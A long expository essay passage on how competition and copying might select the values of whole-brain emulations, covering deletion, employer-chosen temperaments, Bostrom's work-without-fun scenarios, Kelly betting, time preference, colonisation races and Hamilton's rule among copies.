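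Children bring fresh ideas, which a profession made up of copies of one woman might badly need. Hanson replies that another adult can usually provide new ideas more cheaply. That seems right as long as there are plenty of different adults to copy. The argument is weaker if copies of a few dozen people do nearly all the work, but a firm would then need only a few children, and could copy the most useful of them once they grew up. Either way, lineages whose members insist on raising families would shrink as a share of the population. Many emulations might still want children but never have the money.

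### Deletion as forgetting

Suppose Cleo hears of a hundred potential clients, each with one chance in ten of paying 200 for a day's work. Sending a copy to each costs 1,000 in total for hardware and brings in about 2,000. But about ninety copies will earn nothing and be unable to pay for their hardware tomorrow. Cleo will refuse if she sees their deletion as ninety deaths, but she will probably accept if she sees it as ninety people who share her whole past each losing the memory of one bad day.

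Hanson uses nearly this case, and compares the milder attitude to deletion to that of someone who drank too much at a party and can't remember it the next morning. He expects evolution to favour this attitude, because lineages that hold it can take profitable opportunities that others turn down. The attitude also suits ordinary work. Shulman describes saving an emulation at peak productivity, when she is rested and interested, and running a fresh copy from that point for each short task. This works only if the copy doesn't object to being deleted afterwards.

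Part of the population may already lean this way. Hanson reports on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that about half of the people who imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter see the person who steps out as themselves, while nearly everybody who imagines stepping out sees the person who stepped in as themselves. He concludes that we identify more with our past selves than with our future ones. A copy facing deletion would have to identify with another copy who is neither her past nor her future self, and who shares her past only up to this morning. People who are relaxed about transporters might not be relaxed about that, but a few surely would be, and selection would need only a few.

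The strength of this selection depends on how much the alternatives to deletion cost. An emulation who insists that every copy go on living at full speed needs 10 a day for each indefinitely, so she can't take one-day jobs. Slow retirement is much cheaper. A retired copy running at a thousandth of normal speed costs about 0.01 a day, so the 2 left over from one day's work would cover 200 days, although she would live through less than five hours in that time. Pausing and storing a copy costs even less. People who dread deletion but accept storage might therefore compete almost as well as people who don't mind deletion, and their dread could persist for a long time.

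None of this shows whether deleting a copy kills somebody. Bostrom's book treats switching off a copy after use as killing a person in some sense. The belief that deletion is only forgetting would spread because it is profitable, and just as fast if it were false, so even if all emulations centuries later agreed that deletion is harmless, their agreement would be poor evidence.

### Which temperaments employers would copy

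Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks selection would go much further than willingness. In a June 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he notes that the book predicts what emulations would do from what people typically do, but also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. He asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with hardly any personal life who are happy to serve without complaint. If they did, he says, most of the book's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. He adds that such docile emulations would be no threat to mankind.

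Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have already varied a lot. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and workers today put up with being ranked and ordered about far more than foragers would have. Historians still understand the nineteenth-century workers by analogy with people they know. Hanson expects emulations to be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than us, and thinks the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people in the world.

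According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, he tried to measure the disagreement by challenging Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan found them 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% from the same objections, and attributed half of those objections to Caplan taking "robot-like" so literally that emulations would never disagree with one another or need to make excuses.

Caplan also argues that threats would motivate emulations. Hanson had written that employers rarely use pain to motivate skilled workers, which suggests that pain doesn't work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they worked frantically under threat of execution. In a follow-up on Econlib, he explains that past slave owners didn't rely on threats alone because they didn't know what each slave could do, so a quota high enough to make slaves work harder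 would have forced owners to punish most of their workforce. An owner of emulations would know what they could do. According to a July post on Econlib, the owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and hold every other copy to the standard they achieve.

Hanson thinks threats help mainly with routine physical work and do little for people who must be creative, take the initiative or persuade others. Caplan replies that Soviet and Nazi camps existed to crush enemies, not to produce much. This removes some of the evidence against his view but doesn't support it. One weapons programme is weak evidence for a claim about all skilled work. Caplan's two arguments also undermine each other, because an employer who can copy people who love to serve has much less need to frighten them.

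The more important difference is over whether emulations or their owners decide. Caplan assumes that owners control the scans and that few humans will see an emulation as a person, so emulations have no say. Hanson objects that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. That is a good point about the first people scanned, but it is less relevant to what happens to their files later. If emulations choose, selection favours people who find a hard life worth living, whereas owners would select for obedience, largely regardless of whether the emulations find life worth living.

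Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was more pessimistic in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He expected employers to remove most of their emulations' sexual desire almost at once and to add stimulants, until they wanted to think only about the task in hand. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how useful the rest of the mind is. Workers who take breaks get more done, apparently not because they are more motivated. A wandering mind finds hidden problems. People who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build alliances, which love and sex help to form. Hanson's example is Alexander himself, who holds a demanding full-time job and writes long essays in the evenings. Hanson thinks an em economy would want many copies of Alexander much as he is.

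That is a decent argument about people whom nobody can redesign, but it weakens as engineers learn more. A commenter under Hanson's reply pointed out that a single emulation modified to do the same work with 10% less computing could take over a whole industry. In Cleo's case, that would cut her running cost from 10 to 9 and let her copies work for 11. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

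### What selection for work might remove

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two bad long-term outcomes. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", emulations stay conscious, but things people do for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, dancing, philosophy, friendship and parenting, become rare or disappear. People enjoy these because the enjoyment helped their ancestors to reproduce, and nothing guarantees that it will go on helping. The most successful workers might do endless, intense, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

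It would matter a great deal whether these workers were happy. Bostrom came back to this question in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014). He warns against judging their happiness by imagining how we would feel in their place. Somebody could adjust an emulation's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so we could infer little about her feelings from her circumstances. In an unregulated market, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood got the most work done.

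Nobody knows which mood is best for work. People today are mostly fairly happy. In worldwide surveys, they average 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and about 0.52 on a scale of emotional balance from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has been useful in most times and places, it may remain useful. But Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that one was healthy and well liked, in which case humans are more cheerful than efficient work requires. An anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might suit most jobs better. He also describes a hopeful version, in which joyful eagerness is best for work and emulations do their jobs in virtual mountain palaces free of illness and insects. He claims only that we can't rule out the bad version. That is fair, and it supports his recommendation to keep some way of stepping in later.

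In his other outcome, "Mindless Outsourcers", researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different people. An emulation then asks why she should know arithmetic when she can rent a better arithmetic module for the minutes she needs it. The same reasoning applies to language, and eventually to deciding what to do with her life, which an "executive module" could do after scanning her goals. Emulations who keep doing these things themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they produce less for the same money and lose ground. The result may be very complicated organisations with no one in them who feels anything. Bostrom compares them with companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for humans. He fears a rich and busy society with nobody there to enjoy it. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological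 people, since he thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

Bostrom says this might not happen if modules need so much tailoring to each other that the cheapest bundle is about the size of a human mind. If Cleo's arithmetic works well only with her own language and judgement, she gains little by renting somebody else's. He sees no strong reason to rely on that, because copying modules and linking minds at high bandwidth would remove limits that shaped the biological brain. In the comments on Caplan's review, a reader suggested cutting out self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain responsible for it that could be removed while leaving the rest working. That makes quick removal unlikely in early emulations, but it doesn't rule out gradual removal.

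Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which those who keep consciousness and a taste for pleasure could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources and die out, as a species does when a more efficient one takes its food. Or they could survive, perhaps in the same numbers, while everyone else grows. If 1,000 of them hold steady while 1,000 rivals become a million, their share falls from half to a tenth of a percent, though none of them is worse off. He regards both as disasters, but he isn't sure that extinction would follow, because emulations, unlike plants, can form alliances. If mind-scanning let them commit permanently to an alliance, some of the less efficient ones might strike a good bargain during a war and have the winners protect them indefinitely.

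### Keeping the fun

Peter McCluskey, an investor, discussed these worries on his blog Bayesian Investor in 2017. He calls the thing that might disappear X, because people disagree about whether it is consciousness, happiness or something else. He then considers two extreme cases.

In one scenario, emulations lose X in a single identifiable step, and those without it can make more copies. McCluskey wonders who would take that step. If X can't be observed, nobody will ever know whether it has gone. If people care about it only in the abstract, they may be like those who feared that cameras would steal their souls but lost interest in their souls once cameras became useful. He takes more seriously the loss of something real but hard to measure, such as life satisfaction, which the invention of farming may have lowered for thousands of years. People who don't care about X would still multiply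 faster than the rest. He finds this hard to see as a problem while emulations without X work under their owners' full control, but more worrying if they leave to settle galaxies.

McCluskey worries more about the other case, in which X consists of a million small features and giving up one of them doubles the amount a person has of all the others. After ten such trades she has lost ten features in a million and has 1,024 times as much of everything else. Each trade looks excellent, but a million of them would leave her with nothing. His example was that he let a GPS device navigate for him in 2017 and might next let an AI write his blog posts, as many people now do. He takes a little comfort in the thought that nobody would have a selfish reason to take the last step, which would remove all that remains, but by then only one feature would be left to save.

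McCluskey is much less worried by Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, because he thinks engineers could design minds to enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He suspects that work feels bad mostly because people evolved to care about the next few hours or days, while a modern career runs for decades, and he would gladly change his own mind to be comfortable with longer horizons. He admits that he is relying on unproven assumptions. Designing minds this way would remove the misery from Bostrom's scenario, but it wouldn't bring back joking and dancing, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a good life needs variety.

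Even if emulations want to keep their other pleasures, McCluskey worries about the resources needed to store the instructions that make a mind value fun. These would be a tiny share of the resources a mind uses, but tiny handicaps add up. If storing the instructions slowed a lineage's growth by one part in a million per round of copying, the lineage would halve relative to its rivals after about 693,000 rounds, or 1,900 years of daily copying. That leaves a lot of time to agree on a remedy, and he is fairly optimistic about worldwide agreements that take very few resources to obey.

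Shulman argued in 2012, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, that the disadvantage of wanting something besides expansion may be too small to matter. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start settling the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who live rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread. Both would send out self-copying probes carrying an enormous store of technical and astronomical data. An extra instruction to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to the data. Because data is a small part of a probe's mass, he guesses that the instruction would slow travel by about a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts cover 10 billion light years, which is less difference than a few meteorites would make.

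The Eudaimonians succeed by spreading as fast as the Locusts do and creating happy lives only where the frontier has already passed. The expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, so a tiny handicap has only limited time to grow, and error-correcting codes can keep the instruction intact. In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that this would work for a civilisation patient enough to compete as hard as the rest until competing no longer matters, but added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The next commenter pointed out that it is easier to write self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it. Another reader asked whether settled systems would have to use all their resources on defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would give some protection, and that in the worst case people could quickly use up a system's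 resources on good lives before anybody arrived to take them.

An emulated worker like Cleo is a harder case than a probe, because her love of music is part of the mind that does the work and may slow it down every day. She could still use Shulman's strategy, although he doesn't discuss this. She could store a snapshot of herself at little cost and let stripped-down copies earn money until there is enough to wake her. But Shulman's frontier eventually runs out, while a labour market may never reach a point where it is safe to stop competing. The copies holding the money would also have to want her back. McCluskey sees the same danger in sending emulations without X to hold a few galaxies until their owner can fill them with people like himself. If he dies or loses control first, they may keep the galaxies.

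## Desire for resources: saving, patience and risk

A woman with ten times her neighbour's income cannot bear ten times as many children, so extra money increases people's number of descendants only up to a point. Emulations don't have this limit. If a copy costs $10 a day to run, an emulation with an income of $10,000 a day can run a thousand copies, and one with $100,000 a day can run ten thousand. Selection would therefore act on whatever makes a lineage's wealth grow, including how much its members save and which risks they take.

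### Wealth that buys copies

Economists already study something like this among human investors. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) discuss whether markets move wealth towards people who make good decisions, a question they began working on in 1981. They stress that their models are economic, not biological, because markets have no equivalent of genetic inheritance. A good investor gets richer, but she doesn't multiply, and her children may not invest well. Blume and Easley don't discuss emulations, but the comparison with biology would fit them better, because the copies a successful emulation buys of itself would inherit the habits that made it rich.

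Wanting wealth for its own sake can lead to the same behaviour, for a long time, as wanting it in order to make copies. Suppose that three lineages start with 1,000 each, and that money spent on a working copy returns 8% a round while money spent on data-centre shares returns 5%. Members of the first lineage want descendants and are willing to wait for them. Members of the second just like being rich. Both lineages invest in working copies and have about 47,000 each after 50 rounds. Members of the third also like being rich, but they are attached to data centres and buy only data-centre shares, so they end up with about 11,500.

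Once wages have fallen so far that another copy returns only 3%, the lineage that wants money switches to data centres. The lineage that wants descendants may keep buying copies, in which case it will have more members but less wealth than the first. If it is very patient, it will switch too and buy its copies later. So a desire for money could spread through the population without anyone wanting descendants, as long as making copies was the best investment.

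Wanting money in order to spend it on comfort is a handicap. If two lineages earn the same return but one spends an extra 1% of its wealth each round, its wealth halves relative to the other's about every 69 rounds. It may also go bankrupt. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that try to maximize payments to their owners over time, giving earlier payments more weight. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, and eventually a run of losses uses up the reserve. A clan that keeps 1,000 in savings and spends the rest on comfort has the same weakness.

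### How much to bet

How much a lineage should risk depends on whether its members win and lose together. Suppose that each round a court makes a ruling that affects all contract lawyers, and a lineage can bet any share of its wealth on the result. With probability 0.6 the ruling goes its way and the stake doubles. Otherwise it loses the stake. If the lineage bets a share *f* every time, its wealth is multiplied by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Over many rounds about 60% are wins, so the typical growth factor per round is

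(1 + *f*)^0.6 × (1 − *f*)^0.4

A lineage that stakes 20% of its wealth grows about 2% a round. One that stakes 40% shrinks by about a quarter of a percent a round, although the odds are in its favour, because a 40% loss takes more than a 40% gain to repair. One that stakes everything loses everything the first time a ruling goes against it. The best stake is the one at which a slightly larger bet would add as much in the good rounds as it costs in the bad ones:

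0.6 ÷ (1 + *f*) = 0.4 ÷ (1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.2

Gamblers call this the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper. A person will choose this stake if she values every doubling of her wealth equally, so that going from 1,000 to 2,000 pleases her as much as going from a million to two million. Economists call such preferences logarithmic utility. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn, 2003) offers a proof that a population with any other attitude to risk will almost certainly become vanishingly small relative to one with logarithmic utility.

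The qualifier "almost certainly" is needed because bolder lineages do better on average. The table shows how a starting wealth of 1 changes over 100 rulings.

| Share staked each round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| Everything | 0 | 83 million |

The average in the last row comes entirely from the case in which all 100 rulings go the right way, which has a probability of less than one in a billion trillion. A lineage that wanted the highest average number of descendants would still choose that row. So the surviving lineages will almost certainly have logarithmic utility, but this does not mean that cautious betting is best for every goal.

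Hanson reached a similar conclusion in a footnote to his 1994 article. He thought evolution should favour people who value wealth in proportion to its amount, up to the point where they own nearly everything, and that over short periods such people would behave as if they had logarithmic utility. The argument depends on this upper limit, because further wins are worth nothing to a lineage that already owns everything. A lineage that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and stakes everything each round can own the world after 20 wins in a row, but the chance of that is about one in 27,000. Staking 20% each round typically takes almost 700 rounds to get there, so a lineage with that much time has little reason to stake everything.

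### Shared and individual risks

The answer changes if each copy makes her own bet. Suppose 10,000 copies each stake everything on a different case, with the same 0.6 chance of doubling the money, and pool their winnings. About 6,000 will win, so 10,000 stakes become about 12,000, and the clan's money grows about 20% a round. Even a clan of 100 would grow its money by 19 to 20% a round. Pooling is essential, because if each copy kept her own winnings, about 60 of the 10,000 would still have any money after ten rounds, and about one after eighteen.

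Reproductive risks average out across a population only if they are independent. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* compares two populations in which each person has either no children or two, with equal probability. If each person's outcome is independent, the population stays about the same size. If everyone has the same outcome, the first bad generation wipes the population out. The average size is still constant, but only because of a small chance that the population has doubled every generation.

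Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that when the environment varies at random, selection favours individuals who are less averse to separate risks than to risks that hit everyone at once. They may even choose a separate gamble over a shared one with better odds. For example, a clan that stakes everything on separate cases, each with a 0.55 chance of success, grows about 10% a round, whereas betting on shared rulings with a 0.6 chance lets it grow by at most 2%. Heller and Nehama give the usual rule that growth is fastest when utility is logarithmic for shared risks and proportional to wealth for individual ones.

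Hanson wondered in a mailing list post, *Evolved Preferences* (1997), whether this explains why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. It might, but people also tend to worry more about unfamiliar dangers, so the pattern is weak evidence for that explanation.

Copies would find it harder than strangers to keep their risks separate. Lawyers who share a whole past will tend to trust the same dishonest client and miss the same loophole. Suppose that a shared mistake makes every copy lose her case in one round out of twenty, and that the copies win a little more often in the other rounds, so that each copy's overall chance of winning is still 0.6. A clan that keeps staking everything will typically be ruined within about twenty rounds. Its best policy is now to stake 76% of its resources each round, which makes it grow about 11%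 a round instead of 20%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a clan could gain a good deal by employing a few outsiders to check its work.

In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, the extra aversion to shared risk applies to disasters that cut a population's size in an instant, not to gradual changes in its birth and death rates. Emulated lawyers could therefore treat a slow decline in demand for contracts much as they treat their private risks, while taking great care over anything that might delete most of the clan in one day, such as storing every snapshot in the same building.

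### Which investors last

So far the odds have been fixed, but in a market, lineages bet against one another and prices depend on who has money. Blume and Easley's 2007 article summarises their 1992 findings on this case. In their model, each claim investors buy pays out if a particular event happens. The investor who ends up with all the wealth saves at least as large a share of it as anyone else, and divides her savings among the claims in proportion to the true probabilities. A very patient person with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs would invest this way. Rational investors with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk can lose out to people who follow an irrational rule.

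Suppose that two lineages save equally, and that each divides its savings between the possible court rulings in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. The realists correctly put the chance of a favourable ruling at 0.6, and the optimists put it at 0.7. After each favourable ruling the optimists gain 17% relative to the realists (0.7 ÷ 0.6 = 1.17), and after each unfavourable one they lose 25% (0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75). After ten rounds with six favourable rulings, the optimists' wealth relative to the realists has fallen to 80% of its starting level, even though they gained in most rounds. At that rate it halves about every 31 rounds.

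A later paper, Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), weakens the case for logarithmic utility. In its model, investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy, in a complete market, meaning one where they can trade claims on every possible event. Survival then depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs. Attitudes to risk don't affect it, probably because a cautious investor can make up for lower returns by saving more. However, the proof assumes an economy that stays within fixed limits, and an economy of emulations might double every few months for years.

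When people cannot insure against every risk, those with accurate beliefs may still die out. Blume and Easley found that irrational optimists can push the price of an asset so high that realistic investors prefer to spend their money now. The realists' choice is sensible, but they save too little and disappear. Emulations would probably face such gaps in insurance. For example, a clan of contract lawyers might find nobody willing to insure it against the end of contract law. Overconfident lineages could then take over, so the prediction that selection favours accurate beliefs depends on what people can trade.

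### Half a parent's genes

Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. Economists measure this with a discount rate, the yearly return that just persuades somebody to wait. The anthropologist Alan Rogers explained part of this impatience by the way people reproduce. In the example that Rogers gives in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), a mother can use some resources herself or invest them for her daughter, who will receive them on reaching the age her mother is now. The resources would do the daughter as much good then as they would do the mother today. But a gene that inclines the mother to invest has only a one in two chance of being in the daughter. The gene therefore spreads only if the investment at least doubles in one generation. If *r* is the relatedness between giver and receiver, *T* the length of a generation in years and *i* the yearly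 return, it breaks even when

*r* × e^(*iT*) = 1

With *r* = ½ and *T* = 30, *i* is ln 2 ÷ 30, or about 2.3% a year. Rogers used a generation of 28.9 years, from Taiwanese records of 1906, and got 2.4%, which he thought was close to real long-term interest rates. If the daughter were an exact copy, *r* would be 1 and *i* would be zero, and any positive return would be worth waiting for.

Hanson's 1997 post credits the factor of two to a different paper, Hansson and Stuart (1990), *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, but Rogers points out that their model leaves out sexual reproduction. The people selected in it act as if they wanted to maximise the total wellbeing of all generations, weighting them all equally. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that these people save at the rate that gives every generation the highest consumption it can sustain, and that savings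 rates in rich Western countries are well below this. Hansson and Stuart's model therefore fits people who make exact copies of themselves better than it fits people with children.

The 2.3% figure is uncertain. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, point out that mothers give birth at different ages. By Rogers's reasoning, a mother of 20 with a newborn needs her investment to double in 20 years, or 3.5% a year, whereas a mother of 30 needs 2.3%. One market interest rate cannot satisfy both. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) presents a model in which sexual reproduction may make people more patient, because parents put their own survival ahead of their children's, and people who are more likely to be alive later have more reason to wait. These results leave the comparison with humans uncertain,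 but an emulation still has no reason to value a benefit less because it goes to an exact copy of her.

Even a patient emulation might turn down investments that look generous to us. In the simplest models without sex, according to Robson and colleagues, selection produces a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus the death rate. Growth matters because an early descendant has time to leave descendants of her own. If an emulation's wealth can double every three months, 1 invested today becomes 16 in a year, so she should refuse to give up 1 now for 10 in a year. Patience in that economy means being willing to wait a year for any return above 16.

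The death rate would affect patience less among copies than among people. When a reader of his post asked whether the difference between people and copies came from sex, death or both, Hanson answered that it came from sex, because selection doesn't act against an individual's death if it makes room for another with the same essential traits. If a lawyer is deleted after investing her wages, another member of the clan can collect the return. Exact copying doesn't remove the risk that the whole clan disappears. Collins reports that Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson attributed part of human impatience to shared risks of this kind.

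### Patient heirs

Hanson drew these results together in *Evolved Preferences* and forecast a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", Bayesians being people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. He contrasted them with the impatient, optimistic, risk-taking young men of science fiction. The forecast assumes that people will get better at exchanging information without sexual reproduction, so that the longer outlook of asexual reproduction wins out. "Risk-averse" needs qualifying, since Hanson said the same day that large populations should hardly mind individual risks.

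Michael Lorrey replied in *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997) that such a society would be stable, conformist and slow-growing, and that it would not survive an ecological disaster or an attack. But evolved patience need not mean slow growth, because patient people invest more. Anders Sandberg (1997) answered that people who care about long-term results would be more likely to do something about distant dangers. Lorrey's worry about conformity is more serious, because copies who think alike would make the same mistakes, which is the risk in the twenty-round example.

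Sandberg thought that as a civilisation spread through space, its edge would belong to those whose ancestors had expanded fastest, while the careful Bayesians would live in the crowded centre. Hanson replied that if the two regions could make contracts, investors in the centre would pay for expansion at the edge and both would grow equally rich. He added that if the regions were cut off from each other, the argument for patience would apply to each separately, because it doesn't depend on the local growth rate.

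Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion about patience and found it hopeful. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argues that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who today care what happens in a thousand years. Patient investors accumulate more, people who want to shape the future may have more children, and people who care about the government of the next century will use their influence on that instead of on this year's disputes. If patient people own 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows 1% a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half of all wealth after about 460 years and 99.5% after a thousand.

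Christiano expects concerns about the far future to eventually replace concerns about one's own life. He thinks this hasn't happened yet because values are copied poorly. Parents can't reliably pass on their values, and charitable foundations have to hire new staff, who slowly pull them back towards the values of the general population. Emulations could avoid both problems by staffing their institutions with copies. Since people tend to express generous values when they think about the far future, Christiano expects it to be much more altruistic than the present. He admits that his impression of these values comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

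The step from patience to altruism looks weak for emulations. Most people who care about the year 3000 are thinking of others, because they expect to be dead by then. An emulation with stored snapshots could expect to be alive then, so she would have a selfish reason to save for a thousand years. Christiano does limit his claim to a narrow idea of personal identity, which excludes a person who regards all her future copies as herself. Selection for patience would therefore favour both far-sighted altruists and far-sighted egoists.

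A commenter on the post objected that minds that could keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive competition in the meantime. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that people would deal with this, but put the probability below 90%.

### Racing for unowned territory

Saving is worthwhile only if the saver still owns her money when she wants to spend it. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) is about what happens when nobody can own a resource before reaching it. Colonists send small self-reproducing probes, which he calls seeds, from star to star. Whoever lands first keeps the star, because a claim seems hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonists have different values, that they act independently,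 and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the leading edge of colonization.

Suppose that, on average, two of the seeds launched from each star survive to found colonies, and their descendants keep up with the colonization front. A colony could then launch its seeds a little earlier or send them a little farther. It would lose more of them, but more than one would still survive, and its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until colonies put everything into speed and, on average, exactly one seed from each survives, however many it launches.

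The same reasoning favors investing heavily in sturdy seeds. Suppose only one in a trillion ordinary seeds survives the journey. A seed that meets danger at half the rate has a one in a million chance of surviving, the square root of one in a trillion. Each sturdy seed is therefore worth a million ordinary ones, so it makes sense to put up to a million times as many resources into it.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use whatever helps them grow quickly, ignore what happens to the star afterwards, and leave behind resources that would take too long to exploit. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he adds that they would spend very little on luxuries. Those who fell slightly behind would seek risk, because only an unlikely success could bring them back to the front. He gives at least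 a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

The colonists are patient, like the investors in his forecast. In the 1998 model, they will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the front. They also treat risk as the earlier theory predicts, gambling freely with separate seeds and worrying more about dangers such as gamma-ray bursts, which could destroy a whole region. The two cases differ in ownership. Suppose a site with cheap electricity will yield 100 if a lineage builds there today, or 150 if it waits five rounds for better hardware. If money elsewhere earns 5% a round, the 150 is worth about 118 now, so a lineage that owns the site will wait. If the site belongs to whoever builds first, a lineage that waits gets nothing. Rivals will build at once and spend up to nearly 100 to arrive first, so the race can use up almost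 all the value of building there.

Most property on Earth has an owner, so emulations here would mostly face conditions that favour saving. But some things have no owner until somebody reaches them. Hanson suggests that companies colonise the space of possible ideas and designs in a similar way, and a clan that enters a new trade first might keep its customers for a long time. He expects such races to end only if the competitors coordinate. In space, that would take a strong government that acted before the colonists spread out, because nobody far behind the front could influence them afterwards.

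The race also needs many generations for selection to act on. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances between stars and so go through many generations. If probes could cross between galaxies in one journey, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to quite different behaviour. Emulations on Earth could copy themselves daily, so they would depend much more on enforceable property rights to prevent such a race. If rivals could steal a lineage's savings, the lineage would have almost as much reason to spend them quickly as a colonist has to burn up a star.

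## Cooperation between copies

Theft threatens a lineage less if its members guard one another's savings. Whether copies would do that depends partly on how much each would give up for the others, and biologists have a simple rule for when selection favours such sacrifices.

### Hamilton's rule

Worker bees raise the queen's offspring and have few or none of their own. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how selection could favour such behaviour. Let *c* be what helping costs the helper, *b* what the recipient gains, and *r* their relatedness, meaning how much more likely than chance they are to share an inherited trait. Helping spreads if

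*r* × *b* > *c*

To see why, suppose that a share *p* of all lawyers are helpers and every lawyer works with one relative. A helper's partner is also a helper with probability *r* + (1 − *r*) × *p*, and a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability (1 − *r*) × *p*. Helpers therefore receive *r* × *b* more help on average than non-helpers, and lose *c* by helping. The share *p* cancels out, so in this simple case it doesn't matter whether helpers are common or rare.

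Since money buys copies, we can count an emulation's costs and benefits in money. Suppose a lawyer can give up 10 to save another lawyer's client. If the other lawyer is her exact copy, *r* is 1, and selection favours helping whenever the client is worth more than 10. If they are full siblings, *r* is ½ and the client must be worth more than 20. If they are strangers, *r* is 0 and no client is valuable enough, unless the stranger is likely to return the favour.

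This version of the rule assumes that costs and benefits simply add up. According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025), biologists agree that it works when they do, but other cases need more complicated rules. Suppose that two lawyers can win a contract only if both prepare for it. Preparing costs each lawyer 10, and winning brings each of them 30. Preparing then pays if the partner is more than one third likely to prepare too. Siblings always meet that condition, because a preparer's sibling has at least a 50% chance of being a preparer. Strangers meet it only if more than a third of all lawyers already prepare. Exact copies will both do the same thing, so preparing pays if it pays for the pair.

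Hamilton's rule is fairly robust when costs and benefits are additive. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) describes evolving robots whose genes interacted in ways that Hamilton's derivation left out. The rule still correctly predicted every time whether altruism would evolve.

### Relatedness between minds

Only inherited similarity counts towards relatedness. The formula in *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* leaves out any likeness that comes from a shared environment. Two sisters may both be generous because they went to the same school, but they don't pass that generosity on through their genes. An emulation's copies do inherit the effects of her schooling, because these are part of her brain state, so their shared generosity counts, as do their shared opinions and loyalties. The similarity need not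 come from family ties. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the general form of Hamilton's rule covers any cause that makes helpers more likely to meet other helpers.

Copies start with a relatedness of 1 for every trait, then diverge faster in some traits than in others. After thirty years apart, two copies will still speak the same first language but may disagree about night work, or about whether they owe each other anything. So a pair of copies has no single relatedness, unlike siblings, whose relatedness stays at about ½ for almost every gene throughout life. Cooperation between copies depends on their relatedness in the readiness to help.

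A simple model illustrates how quickly relatedness, *r*, could fall. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance per year of having her attitude to helping replaced by that of a random member of the population. After *t* years, two copies are alike by inheritance only if neither's attitude has been replaced, so *r* = 0.95^(2*t*).

| Time since the copies split | Relatedness in readiness to help | Benefit needed to justify a cost of 10 |
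|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9997 | 10 |
| 1 year | 0.90 | 11 |
| 7 years | 0.49 | 21 |
| 20 years | 0.13 | 78 |

The 5% rate is invented, and nobody can measure the real one yet. In this model, copies who split seven years ago are about as related as siblings. These are years of experience, so two lawyers running at a thousand times human speed would diverge that much in less than three days. One-day workers who start from the same snapshot would keep a relatedness close to 1 indefinitely. A copy who becomes selfish after the split is a different problem, because her sisters don't share the change and may keep helping her.

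### What self-sacrificing copies could do

If copies are this closely related, selection should favour large sacrifices for one another. Shulman (2010) compares copies to social insects and to the cells of a body in a seminar talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, the paper on the same subject, describes what a superorganism could gain from its members' willingness to die for it.

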